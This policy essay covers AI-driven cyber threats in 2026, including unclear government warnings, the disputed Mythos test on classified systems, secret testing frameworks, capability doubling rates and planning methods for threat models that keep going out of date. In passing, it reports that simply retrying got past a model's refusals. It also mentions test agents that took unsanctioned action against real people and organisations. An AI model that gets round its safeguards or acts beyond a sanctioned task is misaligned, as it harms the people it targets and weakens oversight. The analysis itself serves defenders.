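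When the NSA urged a rapid change of encryption in December 2026, some readers wondered whether it had already known about the weaknesses. Soghoian says only people with access to classified information could answer that. He argues that if the NSA had known and kept quiet, everyone would have lost years in which they could have made the change calmly. He therefore wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in decisions this large.

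A government could reduce the conflict without splitting the agency. It could have a civilian body such as CISA argue for repair, record the date each agency learned of a flaw, and let an inspector general check the record afterwards. The public would learn little from this, but officials would know that somebody might later ask what they knew and when.

### Three official disclosures

UK AISI's reports on the Astra models and Kimi K3 are the most useful of the official disclosures of 2026. They include the number of runs, the test conditions and the institute's own mistakes, so readers can judge how far the results support a claim about real companies. The reports are less useful for making decisions, because they include no rule for what the government will do in response to a score, and the Astra report appeared only after OpenAI had launched the stronger model.

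American testers may have become less free to publish in this way. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that days after the President signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model assessments. In July, CAISI still published a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, so either the reported instruction was narrower than it sounds or someone made an exception for that model.

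In the Five Eyes statement of 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber agencies told business leaders to act quickly but gave no evidence. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* noted that they cited no classified sources or methods for their conclusion, and that most of the guidance had not changed in decades. The agencies themselves wrote that their five practical steps, such as reducing what is reachable from the internet and replacing unsupported systems, were "not new, but are now urgent", according to the text on the NSA's site.

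The advice is familiar but useful, since an organisation that took all five steps would be much safer. A security manager who has been asking for money for years can also show the board the signatures on the statement. The forecast is unclear, though. The agencies wrote that frontier models would probably exceed industry expectations and transform attack and defence, then added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They did not specify what would happen within months. CyberScoop took this to mean that advanced hacking capability would become broadly available to the public within the year, which is a reasonable guess, but the agencies didn't clearly say so.

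A forecast without an event, a date or a probability can't turn out false, so nobody can base a planning assumption on it. Readers will also fill in the missing parts themselves. The six agencies' warning didn't mention China, but Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, responded that it underscored what his committee had heard about China being months or even weeks from matching American AI.

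In their statement of 2 December, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA said that American companies "have disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They expected criminals and hostile states to get similar capabilities in time, and called for faster upgrades. They did not name the cryptography affected or give any timelines or technical requirements, as The Paypers reported.

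This claim was at least about something that had already happened, but it left out which systems were weak, how weak they were and what an attack would cost. Readers spent the following days trying to work that out.

### How experts filled the gaps

The NSA published two more documents the same day for people who run classified and military networks. In its press release, the agency called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told those operators to immediately accelerate their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms that should resist a future quantum computer. The joint statement described the threat as not immediate and widespread, so anyone who read both had to reconcile the two descriptions.

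The two can be consistent. A threat that is not both immediate and widespread could still be immediate but confined to a few rich attackers. Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptography library of the Go programming language, suggests this reading in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. But an ordinary reader would probably take the phrase to mean that there was nothing to worry about for now, and an agency that meant something narrower should have said so.

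Valsorda also tried to work out which algorithms were affected. The NSA told operators in its technical guidance to look for any methods it had not approved. Those methods include P-256 and Curve25519, two 256-bit elliptic curves that secure much of the web, but not RSA, an older and equally common method. He concluded that the AI companies had probably found an attack on 256-bit curves that works on ordinary computers.

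Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list with less confidence. The NSA's May 2025 guidance had already specified a larger curve, P-384, and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected those choices in December with or without a new attack.

The force of this objection is clearer with numbers. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that somebody has found a new weakness in the 256-bit curves. She thinks the NSA would have issued this list with a probability of 95% if that were so, and 90% if it were not. After seeing the list, her estimate should be

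(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 51%.

The list barely changes anything. Valsorda had better evidence of urgency, because the NSA was now accepting the combined use of old and new algorithms after previously recommending against it. But the NSA might have made that change whichever algorithm was at risk.

Others said they had private information. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, wrote that a source he considered reliable had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier is a well-known cryptographer, but he was relying on one unnamed source, and he warned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can exploit the weakness in practice. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing, and he told people to assume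 that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected, according to Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories, according to Soghoian. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* reports that the cryptography researcher Nadim Kobeissi called the claim about 256-bit curves a hypothesis and saw no reason to panic. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

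The confusion grew because Anthropic had published unrelated research on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The company had shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it, and said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) says it was unclear whether the government's warning referred to this research. It probably didn't, because the NSA mentioned several companies and left the lattice-based standards unchanged. NIST's statement of 3 December didn't settle the matter. Soghoian notes that the agency expressed confidence in its new standards in light of Anthropic's research, but named no algorithm and did not appear to address the private disclosures.

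A small bank that couldn't change everything at once and needed a stopgap would have found conflicting advice. Prince's advice implied that RSA was no safer than elliptic curves, while Valsorda thought RSA might do for a while. The NSA's guidance suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, but the document was aimed primarily at people who run classified systems. The advice itself puzzled Schneier at first. The post-quantum algorithms are relatively new and less studied, so he would have expected AI to find more weaknesses in them than in the old ones.

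British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but described it as "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register that Tsai quotes. The NCSC referred organisations to the timetable it published in 2025 and still recommended a measured approach for most of them. A company with offices in London and Washington could reasonably have been unsure how fast to move.

The agencies had good reasons to be vague. A weakness in the mathematics can't be patched in a week, because the affected method may be used in millions of devices. Other laboratories with similar models might also reproduce the attack if they knew where to look. But the secret probably won't last long. Schneier mentions a report that OpenAI had told its researchers to stop working on breaking cryptography, and expects this to help for only a few months, until open models catch up. The agencies also gave every capable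 rival a reason to search when they announced that there was something to find.

It seems right that they withheld the attack. It is harder to judge from outside whether they should have named the algorithm, since that depends on how far the name would narrow the search. But they could have said, with little downside, which existing methods were still acceptable as stopgaps for ordinary organisations, whether an attack was within reach of criminals or only of states, and when the next update would come. The companies the government had briefed may have known all this already, while a town council had to decide which experts on the internet to believe.

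### What happened when the NSA tested Mythos

By late June 2026, two accounts of the same event were circulating. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had relayed a claim that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. An unnamed US official then told the Associated Press that the model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive classified systems during an authorised exercise. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that intelligence agencies had run the model on their own systems to see what it would find, a practice known as red-teaming.

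| Question | What is public | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Did US agencies try Mythos on classified systems? | Both accounts agree that it worked on such systems; the official described an authorised test | Best supported, but the details rest on one unnamed official |
| Did it find weaknesses within hours? | Both accounts imply it | The same |
| Did it break in? | Warner's version has it breaking in; the official spoke only of finding vulnerabilities | Disputed |
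| How much did it get into or affect? | "Almost all" of the NSA's systems in one version; no number in the other | Disputed |
| What access and human help did it have at the start? | Nothing | Unknown |
| How serious were the flaws, and has anyone fixed them? | Nothing | Unknown |
| Would ordinary tools have found the same flaws? | Nothing | Unknown |

The dispute concerns the difference between finding a vulnerability and completing an intrusion. Constantin stresses that the official did not claim Mythos had exploited anything within hours. But Constantin does not report the official denying it either, so the statement can't prove that Warner's version was false. The two men may also have been describing different parts of the same exercise, or someone between the testers and the senator may have changed "found a way in" to "got in".

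Calling it an authorised test only addresses the worry that an outsider had attacked the NSA. Defenders can't tell from this how strong the model is, since an authorised tester can break into everything or nothing.

The exercise deserved a proper account because export controls on Anthropic's models were in force at the time and members of Congress were trying to judge how dangerous such models were. Anyone who believed Warner's version might have supported much stricter controls and concluded that ordinary defences were pointless. The exercise might have seemed like a routine scan to people who had heard only about "vulnerabilities".

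The NSA could have prevented much of this with a few sentences that named no system. For instance:

> We ran Mythos against some of our classified networks in an authorised test. It started with an ordinary employee's access and found several serious vulnerabilities within hours. Our staff confirmed that it could have used some of them to reach restricted data. We have fixed the most serious ones. We did not test whether our security team would detect it.

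The details here are invented, but each sentence gives information missing from the public accounts. If the agency has to keep some of this information secret, it can still state whether the model only found flaws or also used them. It should write the public version before it briefs legislators, so that they have something accurate to repeat.

### Should the August framework stay secret?

The White House's framework for testing frontier models raises the same problem for a whole system of decisions, because the administration doesn't plan to publish it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework, and its staff member Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*,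 reported on 3 September on legal action involving the non-profit group Protect Democracy, amid allegations that the government could be using the framework to hide manipulation and corruption. The suit is aimed at the framework's secrecy, which prevents anyone outside the government from checking those allegations.

The more ordinary argument for publication is that developers and their customers need to plan. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will review it. When the export-control order made Anthropic's models unavailable for nineteen days, universities, banks and health systems that depended on them had no published criteria for judging when access might return. About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models in August, and De Mooy notes that nobody has published how they were chosen.

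One reason for secrecy is that tests become less useful once developers can train on them, as may have happened with ExploitBench. A company that wanted to avoid review could also train its model to do badly on known tasks. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the tasks which attacks the NSA worries about most or knows how to carry out.

Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy on other grounds. He accepts that secret medicine approvals or car-safety tests would be unacceptable, but he thinks the framework is mainly meant to give the government a head start on what is coming. A head start could be valuable for both attack and defence, and a government would want to keep it private. He also doubts there is much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

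His first point is a good reason to keep the findings secret, but not to keep the rules secret. If the framework is immature, publishing it would let outside experts improve it and would stop customers from assuming that a reviewed model is safe. The strongest arguments for secrecy all concern the content of the tests. They aren't reasons to withhold how long a review may last or how many models have been through one.

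### Public thresholds with classified tests

De Mooy proposes a middle course, modelled on export controls. For decades the US has published the thresholds at which its controls on encryption and computing hardware apply, such as key length in bits, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether the rules covered them without learning what the government could break.

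The comparison is helpful, but a developer can't measure hacking capability as directly as it can count the bits in a key. The obvious substitute is the amount of computing used in training. California's SB 1047 and a 2026 bill in Congress set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. De Mooy accepts computing power as a first screen but not as a measure of danger, because more efficient methods need less of it and cheap later training can add new skills.

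A public threshold based on capability would have to describe a task. It might cover any model that completes a simulated attack like The Last Ones in at least 5 of 10 attempts, with no hints and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The government would use secret ranges of similar difficulty to decide whether a model meets the threshold, and developers could practise on ranges it had retired.

This would have worked well for the clearest cases. OpenAI would have known months ahead that the Astra models were covered, and the developer of a small chatbot would have known that its model was not. It would be less reliable for models near the threshold of five successes in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would still reach the threshold about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would miss it about 17% of the time. The rule would have to require more runs, or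 a second round when a result is close.

The threshold would also go out of date, so the government would need to publish revisions. A developer could keep a model just below the threshold, or release one that users could raise above it with a better scaffold. Officials would need the power to examine such models below the threshold, and would have to give written reasons for doing so.

Keeping the threshold secret reduces none of these problems. It still goes out of date and is still noisy near the boundary, but nobody outside government can see this happening. Publishing this kind of threshold seems to do little harm, because UK AISI already publicly describes The Last Ones and reports how models do on it. The government should avoid basing a threshold on a particular type of real system, since that might reveal where it thinks the country is weak.

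The middle course can't provide assurance that the secret tests measure what the public threshold describes. A few outside experts with security clearances, ideally people who don't work for the NSA, would have to compare the two. De Mooy would add yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, and prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. With those additions, public thresholds and classified tests seem clearly better than the present arrangement, and they would reveal very little that an adversary could use.

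### A template for a public warning

The template below tries to avoid the faults of the June and December statements. The example turns the July 2026 tests of Kimi K3 into a warning for small organisations, dated 23 July. The test results and release date are real, but the likelihood, deadlines and triggers are invented. Before publishing, an agency should show the draft to somebody who hasn't read the assessment and ask what they would do first after reading it. The draft isn't ready if they can't answer or if their answer is wrong.

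| Part | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What has changed | One sentence that names the model, product or method | Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has initial access. |
| When it matters | A date or an event | Its maker plans to let anyone download it by 27 July. After that, nobody can withdraw it. |
| Who should act | A group whose members can recognise themselves | Organisations with no one watching their networks outside office hours. |
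| What to do first | One or two steps, with a fallback | Install overdue patches on every system that faces the internet by 27 July. Disconnect any that you can't patch. |
| How we know | The evidence, with its main limits | In a government test, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders. |
| How likely it is | A term with its range, about a definite event | Criminals will likely (55–75%) use this model against small organisations by the end of October. |
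| How sure we are | Confidence, in a separate sentence | Our confidence is low because we can't see how people use models on their own computers. |
| What is missing | Anything unknown, and the kind of detail withheld | We don't know how the model would do against an alert security team. We have left out how it carried out the attack. |
| What would change this | Events that anyone can check | We will raise the warning if investigators confirm an attack with this model, or if it completes the same test in at least 5 of 10 attempts. |
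| Next update | A fixed date, even if there is no news | 20 August, or within two days of either event above. |

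## How quickly a threat model goes out of date

The Five Eyes cyber agencies warned in June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. A stronger claim is that a threat model can go out of date within days. An agency that promises its next update for 20 August assumes that nothing important will change before then.

AI models improve fast enough to make a yearly assessment badly out of date, but a week of ordinary progress changes very little. When a threat model goes out of date within days, the cause is usually a single event, such as a release or a published exploit, and it usually affects only part of the document.

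### How fast the time horizon has doubled

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that frontier models' time horizon on hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. That December, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the same rate for "some areas" of AI. By February 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Then it tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both did much better than either trend predicted. In May AISI wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it couldn't yet tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

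Other researchers have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm working with ten security professionals, estimated that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. UK AISI also recalculated the trend in software tasks using data from METR, a research non-profit.

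| Estimate | Doubling time | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | Hacking tasks, 50% and 80% success |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months since late 2024 | Hacking tasks, 80% success |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | Hacking tasks |
| METR data, recalculated by UK AISI, May 2026 | 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 with Mythos Preview | Software tasks, 80% success |

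The February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model UK AISI leaves out. The estimate is still weakest on the hardest tasks, because only six take eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

The token limit matters more than the choice of models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (summer 2026) compared horizons at limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the horizon doubled every four months at the lower limit, it would double about every two and a half months at the higher one (4/1.6).

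A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, and millions on one that would take an hour. Newer models also make better use of a high limit. For the strongest models, raising the limit increased the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, about as much as eleven months of progress would add at a four-month doubling time.

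Little of this reached the public. In April, the British government told business leaders in an open letter that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, down from every eight, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. A reader could easily have taken this to mean the danger doubles every four months.

AISI had posted no newer doubling time on its blog by late October. The December result on Zero Energy doesn't provide one either, because the institute has too few ranges to estimate time horizons from them. But the institute said that progress in 2026 had been faster than it forecast, even though it kept revising its forecasts upwards, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report.

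### What the doubling time means for reviews

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over a review interval of *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

| Doubling time | After a week | After three months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2% longer | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 3% longer | 1.6 times | 5.9 times |
| 4 months | 4% longer | 1.7 times | 8 times |
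| 2.5 months | 7% longer | 2.3 times | 28 times |

If the horizon doubles every four months, a year-old assessment describes models with an eighth of the current horizon and is too old to rely on. A week-old assessment is about 4% out, far less than the measurement error, so a team that re-estimated the trend every week would mostly be recording noise.

The formula can also be solved for time. A plan that can tolerate growth by a factor of *k* needs a review after *d* × log₂ *k* months. With a four-month doubling time, a plan that still works when the horizon is 50% longer would last 4 × log₂ 1.5 = 2.3 months. With the eight-month doubling time that UK AISI still estimated in November 2025, it would have lasted nearly five months.

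### Why eight times the horizon isn't eight times the risk

Risk depends on how often attackers succeed and how much damage they do, and neither necessarily rises at the same rate as the horizon. If breaking into a company would take an expert 20 hours, a model whose horizon grows from one hour to eight will still rarely succeed, so the company's risk barely changes. One or two more doublings could make success routine. The same eightfold growth adds very little risk for a company with an unpatched flaw that any model could already exploit two years ago.

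Even in simulated attacks, models' progress doesn't match the growth in their time horizons. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports the NCSC's finding that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one eighteen months earlier. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon would have grown about 14-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough, because the tests were different and a model can't complete more steps than the simulated attack contains. The NCSC also noted that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect, and a longer time horizon doesn't by itself make them harder to detect.

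### What can change within days

Capability arrives in jumps that the smooth curve doesn't show. The frontier may hardly move for weeks, and then a developer releases a model that accounts for several months of the trend. An update to an existing model can also produce a jump. UK AISI changed its estimate of what frontier models could do because of a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview that it received in the spring.

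An assessment can also change faster than the threat. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said that tests "over the past few days" had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in its model Astra. An assessment from 1 August that put Astra below that level was out of date within a week. OpenAI had not released the model, so criminals could do no more on 8 August than before, but defenders had been warned.

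Other events change the threat itself, such as the release of a strong open-weight model. The model's built-in refusals may offer little protection. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks, but that retrying was enough to get past the refusals.

| Event | Assumption it can overturn | Example |
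|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a much stronger closed model | How much skill attackers can rent | GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November 2026 |
| A developer publishes a strong model's weights | That somebody can cut attackers off | Kimi K3, planned for 27 July 2026 |
| Somebody publishes an exploit | That a system is safe until the next scheduled patch | CSA Singapore's warning about attacks within hours |
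| Users find a way round a model's safeguards | That the model will refuse to help | DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals |
| Somebody leaks or steals a closed model's weights | That criminals are months behind | Hypothetical |
| A government or company withdraws a model | That defenders can keep using it | The export controls of June 2026 |

Suppose events that make part of an agency's threat model out of date happen at random, once every two months on average. The chance of at least one before the next review is 1 − e^(−*t*/2), where *t* is the number of months between reviews. That is about 11% for weekly reviews and 78% for quarterly ones. More frequent reviews would help, but it takes less work to watch for these events and correct the affected line of the threat model when one happens.

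### Checking the NCSC's 2025 forecast

Checking an old forecast shows which kinds of judgement last. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, uses the British probability scale throughout, so a reader can check it line by line. The NCSC warned at the time that technical surprise was likely. The forecast's end date is slightly unclear, because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

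The verdicts below are as of early December 2026, and the dates are those of the evidence. "Holding" means the evidence so far is consistent with the judgement, and "overtaken" means the evidence contradicts it.

| Judgement of May 2025 | Term used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make parts of intrusions more effective and efficient | Almost certainly | Holding (September 2026): Anthropic found every class of attacker giving such work to models |
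| Attacks will become more frequent and intense as a result | Almost certainly | Undecided (November 2026): the NCSC's chief still spoke of an unprecedented rise as a prospect |
| AI will improve existing techniques rather than create new kinds of threat | Highly likely | Holding (November 2026): the NCSC saw no AI use that enabled a new class of attack |
| Attackers will exploit newly disclosed flaws even sooner than within days | Almost certainly | Holding (April 2026), though the evidence consists of official warnings more than measurements |
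| In the near term, only highly capable states will harness AI's full potential in advanced operations | None | Overtaken (September 2026) |
| More states and other groups will get AI-enabled intrusion tools | Highly likely | Holding (November 2026): the FBI reported various malicious actors using ARTEX |
| Skilled attackers will use AI automation to evade detection and scale up | Highly likely | Holding (August 2026): one espionage group's agents kept rebuilding malware that security products had detected |
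| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Undecided |
| A divide will open between systems that keep pace and a large number that don't | Almost certainly | Holding (November 2026), but the NCSC is mostly repeating its own judgement |
| Somebody will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Undecided (December 2026) |

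The evidence on new classes of attack comes from the NCSC's annual review, as summarised in techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, so the agency is assessing its own judgements in two or three rows. Some judgements could also hardly have been wrong, such as the NCSC's statement that insufficient security would almost certainly give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI.

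The NCSC's forecast about fully automated attacks is the hardest to assess. The Astra models' success on the Zero Energy cyber range doesn't refute it, because the forecast was about real attacks. People still made the main decisions in the 2025 espionage campaign, as the NCSC had predicted.

The best counterexample is the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which nobody ordered. AISI has disclosed a similar incident in which agents in one of its own cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Whether these incidents count depends on whether an "attack" requires a human attacker. The NCSC was writing about what hostile groups would do, and there is no confirmed public case of such a group launching an advanced attack and leaving a model to finish it alone.

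A confirmed case still wouldn't prove the forecast was bad, because "unlikely" on the British scale allows roughly a 30% chance. If a rival analyst had put the chance at 70% and the NCSC at 30%, and a reader trusted them equally, one confirmed attack should raise the reader's trust in the rival from 50% to 70%.

The next sentence in the assessment is more out of date. In it, the NCSC wrote, without giving a probability, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". After July 2026, this was no longer a sound planning assumption, because models had shown that they could get into a live network without a person directing them.

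The overtaken judgement matters most to ordinary organisations. The NCSC expected states with money, good training data and expertise to get the most out of AI, while other groups adapted commercial and open models. But the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates carried out their three-hour cloud takeover with a commercial model. Some states adapt existing models too. The NCSC has observed Russian hackers retraining open models rather than building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The NCSC could partly defend its judgement by pointing to the phrase "full potential", since Anthropic found no hacking cases that involved its strongest models. But a hospital that read the sentence in 2025 and left advanced AI-assisted attacks to the intelligence agencies would have been badly prepared.

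RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that by June 2026 the NCSC had a newer forecast: by 2028, attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. This is easier to check than most of the 2025 judgements because it combines an event, a probability and a date, although people could still disagree about what counts as "at scale".

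In December Peter Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date, according to Help Net Security. That rule would cover the NCSC's own assessment, most of which still holds. Organisations can use the date to decide which analyses to reread, but it is a poor reason to discard them all.

### Which assumptions go out of date fastest

In the audit, the failed judgement was about who could use the technology and how well, while judgements about which weaknesses attackers would exploit have lasted better. The same distinction helps sort the assumptions in a plan. The lifetimes below are estimates.

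| Assumption | Roughly how long it lasts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can't yet exploit this published flaw | Hours to days | One working exploit is enough to end it |
| Attackers can't get a model this good | Until the next release or leak | Nobody controls all the developers |
| An attack takes this long and costs this much | About three months | GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost less than half as much as that of a model launched about ten weeks earlier |
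| Open-weight models are this many months behind | Three to six months | UK AISI has already cut its estimate once, and Haigh was using 4–6 months by December |
| An attack like this needs an expert | Six months to a year | Skill passes from closed models to open ones |
| These groups want to attack us | A year or more, barring a crisis | Motives depend on money and politics more than on AI |
| These are the systems we own, and these people run them | Until the organisation changes something | No model release affects it |
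| We can isolate a system and restore it from backups | Years, with regular tests | It works whoever the attacker is |

The measures in the bottom two rows can still fail, but through neglect. An inventory is out of date as soon as somebody connects a server without recording it, and an untested backup may not restore. The router error in Zero Energy is a small example of a network that lacked the isolation specified in its design.

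Durable measures can also depend on an unstated assumption that changes quickly. Suppose a company keeps good backups and checks its logs every morning. Its plan works if an intruder needs several days to reach the backups, because somebody will notice first, but it fails if the intruder needs only three hours. The backups are still useful, but the company then has to separate them better from the rest of the network or monitor the network at night.

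Plans don't last if they depend on many assumptions that could soon become false. If ten assumptions each have an independent 20% chance of failing within three months, the chance that at least one fails is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With three such assumptions, it is 49%. With ten assumptions that each have a 2% chance of failing, it is only 18%. A planner who can replace "attackers will need a week" with "we can rebuild the payroll system from nothing in two days" removes an assumption that could soon become false.

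### Old advice, or a new start?

Haigh acknowledged in December that none of his advice was new. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he said that the necessary tools and standards already exist, but that the need to use them has become more urgent. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports that ministers likewise recommended the same steps in April against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones.

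The incident data mostly supports them. The NCSC helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or exploitation of remote services, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. These methods would have been familiar to security managers ten years ago. However, the figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and the year ended before OpenAI launched Astra.

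Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout takes the opposite view. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, he argues that defenders have to change their core assumption and expect attackers to use AI agents at every stage, from reconnaissance to adapting once inside, and that security teams working at human speed will struggle to keep up. Forescout sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but the three-hour cloud takeover suggests that he is right about speed. Yet he also accepts that AI can't compensate for poor knowledge of one's own systems, weak separation between networks or missing patches, which make up most of the NCSC's list.

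The NCSC's position has changed more than "not new" suggests. In its annual review, the agency accepted that organisations can't find and manually patch every flaw as fast as machines can discover them. Haigh also told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Organisations have long been told to patch, but this deadline is new. A town council with one overworked technician couldn't meet it through effort alone. It would need automatic updates and someone with the authority to take the payments site offline at midnight.

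So the list of things to protect and the basic measures can stay, but planners need to rethink every deadline, every step that waits for a person's approval, and every part of the plan that depends on attackers being slow, few or unskilled.

### Signs that an organisation is using a stale threat model

- It dates from 2025 or earlier, or somebody has changed the date on the cover since then without changing a single judgement.
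- It reserves "sophisticated" attacks for foreign states, so a small organisation can conclude that nobody capable would bother with it.
- It assumes a person at a keyboard. Typical symptoms are no monitoring at weekends and a response plan that allows a day for the first meeting.
- The patching deadlines rest on an estimate of how long attackers need to write an exploit, and nobody can remember when anyone made it.
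- It relies on AI companies to refuse harmful requests and ban bad customers, and has no entry for open-weight models.
- It quotes a test score or a doubling time without the date, the token limit or the state of the safeguards.
- It still lists only people as attackers, even after July 2026.
- Its owner can't name an event that would make them change it.
- The pages on AI are new after every headline, but the list of the organisation's own systems is two years old.

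## Writing a plan that can be revised quickly

An organisation whose threat model goes partly out of date every few months can't write a new plan each time, because training staff, signing contracts and agreeing budgets take too long. Most of the plan has to stay valid when the threat changes, and the rest has to be easy to replace.

Planners in other fields have had this problem for decades. The US Army faced it when the Cold War ended, and Dutch water managers face it because they don't know how far the sea will rise. Researchers call it deep uncertainty: nobody can say with confidence how likely each future is. Two of the methods they developed for it suit hacking threats fairly well.

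### Assumption-based planning

The think tank RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method, in which planners start from an existing plan and look for ways it could fail.

Planners begin by listing the plan's assumptions, including those that nobody has written down. An assumption is important if its failure would require major changes to the plan. The planners then ask which of these could plausibly fail during the period the plan covers, even if failure is unlikely. If the list gets too long, they can rank the assumptions by importance multiplied by the chance of failure, but the RAND team advised against cutting it early because the disappearance of the Soviet threat to Europe once looked unlikely enough to delete.

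Planners write a signpost, a shaping action and a hedging action for each assumption that survives this sorting. A hospital might assume, for example, that the maker of its booking system will keep supplying patches. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption is weakening, such as the maker announcing the end of support. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true, such as paying for a longer support contract. A hedging action prepares for the assumption's failure, such as training staff to take bookings by phone. Planners find hedging actions by imagining that the assumption has already failed and working out what they would wish they had done.

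Good signposts are hard to find because they have to be unambiguous and difficult to fake. One Army exercise used a scenario in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. No single UN intervention would have proved that this was happening, so planners would have had to judge a series of them. Similarly, a single striking test result from an AI model doesn't prove a broader change.

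Dewar and colleagues recommend asking insiders about a plan's assumptions and outsiders about what might change. For the Army, they told 16 experts to imagine having slept for 30 years. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions before working out what the Army's job now was. The questions showed what the experts thought might have changed. A hospital could do a similar exercise in an afternoon by asking its staff to imagine having slept for 18 months and to say what they would want to know before reconnecting the network.

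According to Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, the method has spread beyond the Army to users including the other US armed services, at least two foreign militaries, a large water district, universities and a Fortune 100 company. In late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The market fell before the company had fully considered the alternative, so it was less surprised than it would otherwise have been, but still not ready.

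That example is about as strong as the evidence gets. The RAND team acknowledged that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, or prove it by following one plan without a competing plan for comparison. They judged the method by whether planners found it useful, which is a low bar. Dewar adds that the method is unlikely to uncover much in a stable world.

### Plans with expiry conditions

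Assumption-based planning helps people notice that a plan is failing, but it gives them less guidance on the order in which to replace its parts. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined an approach derived from the RAND method with maps of possible actions over time.

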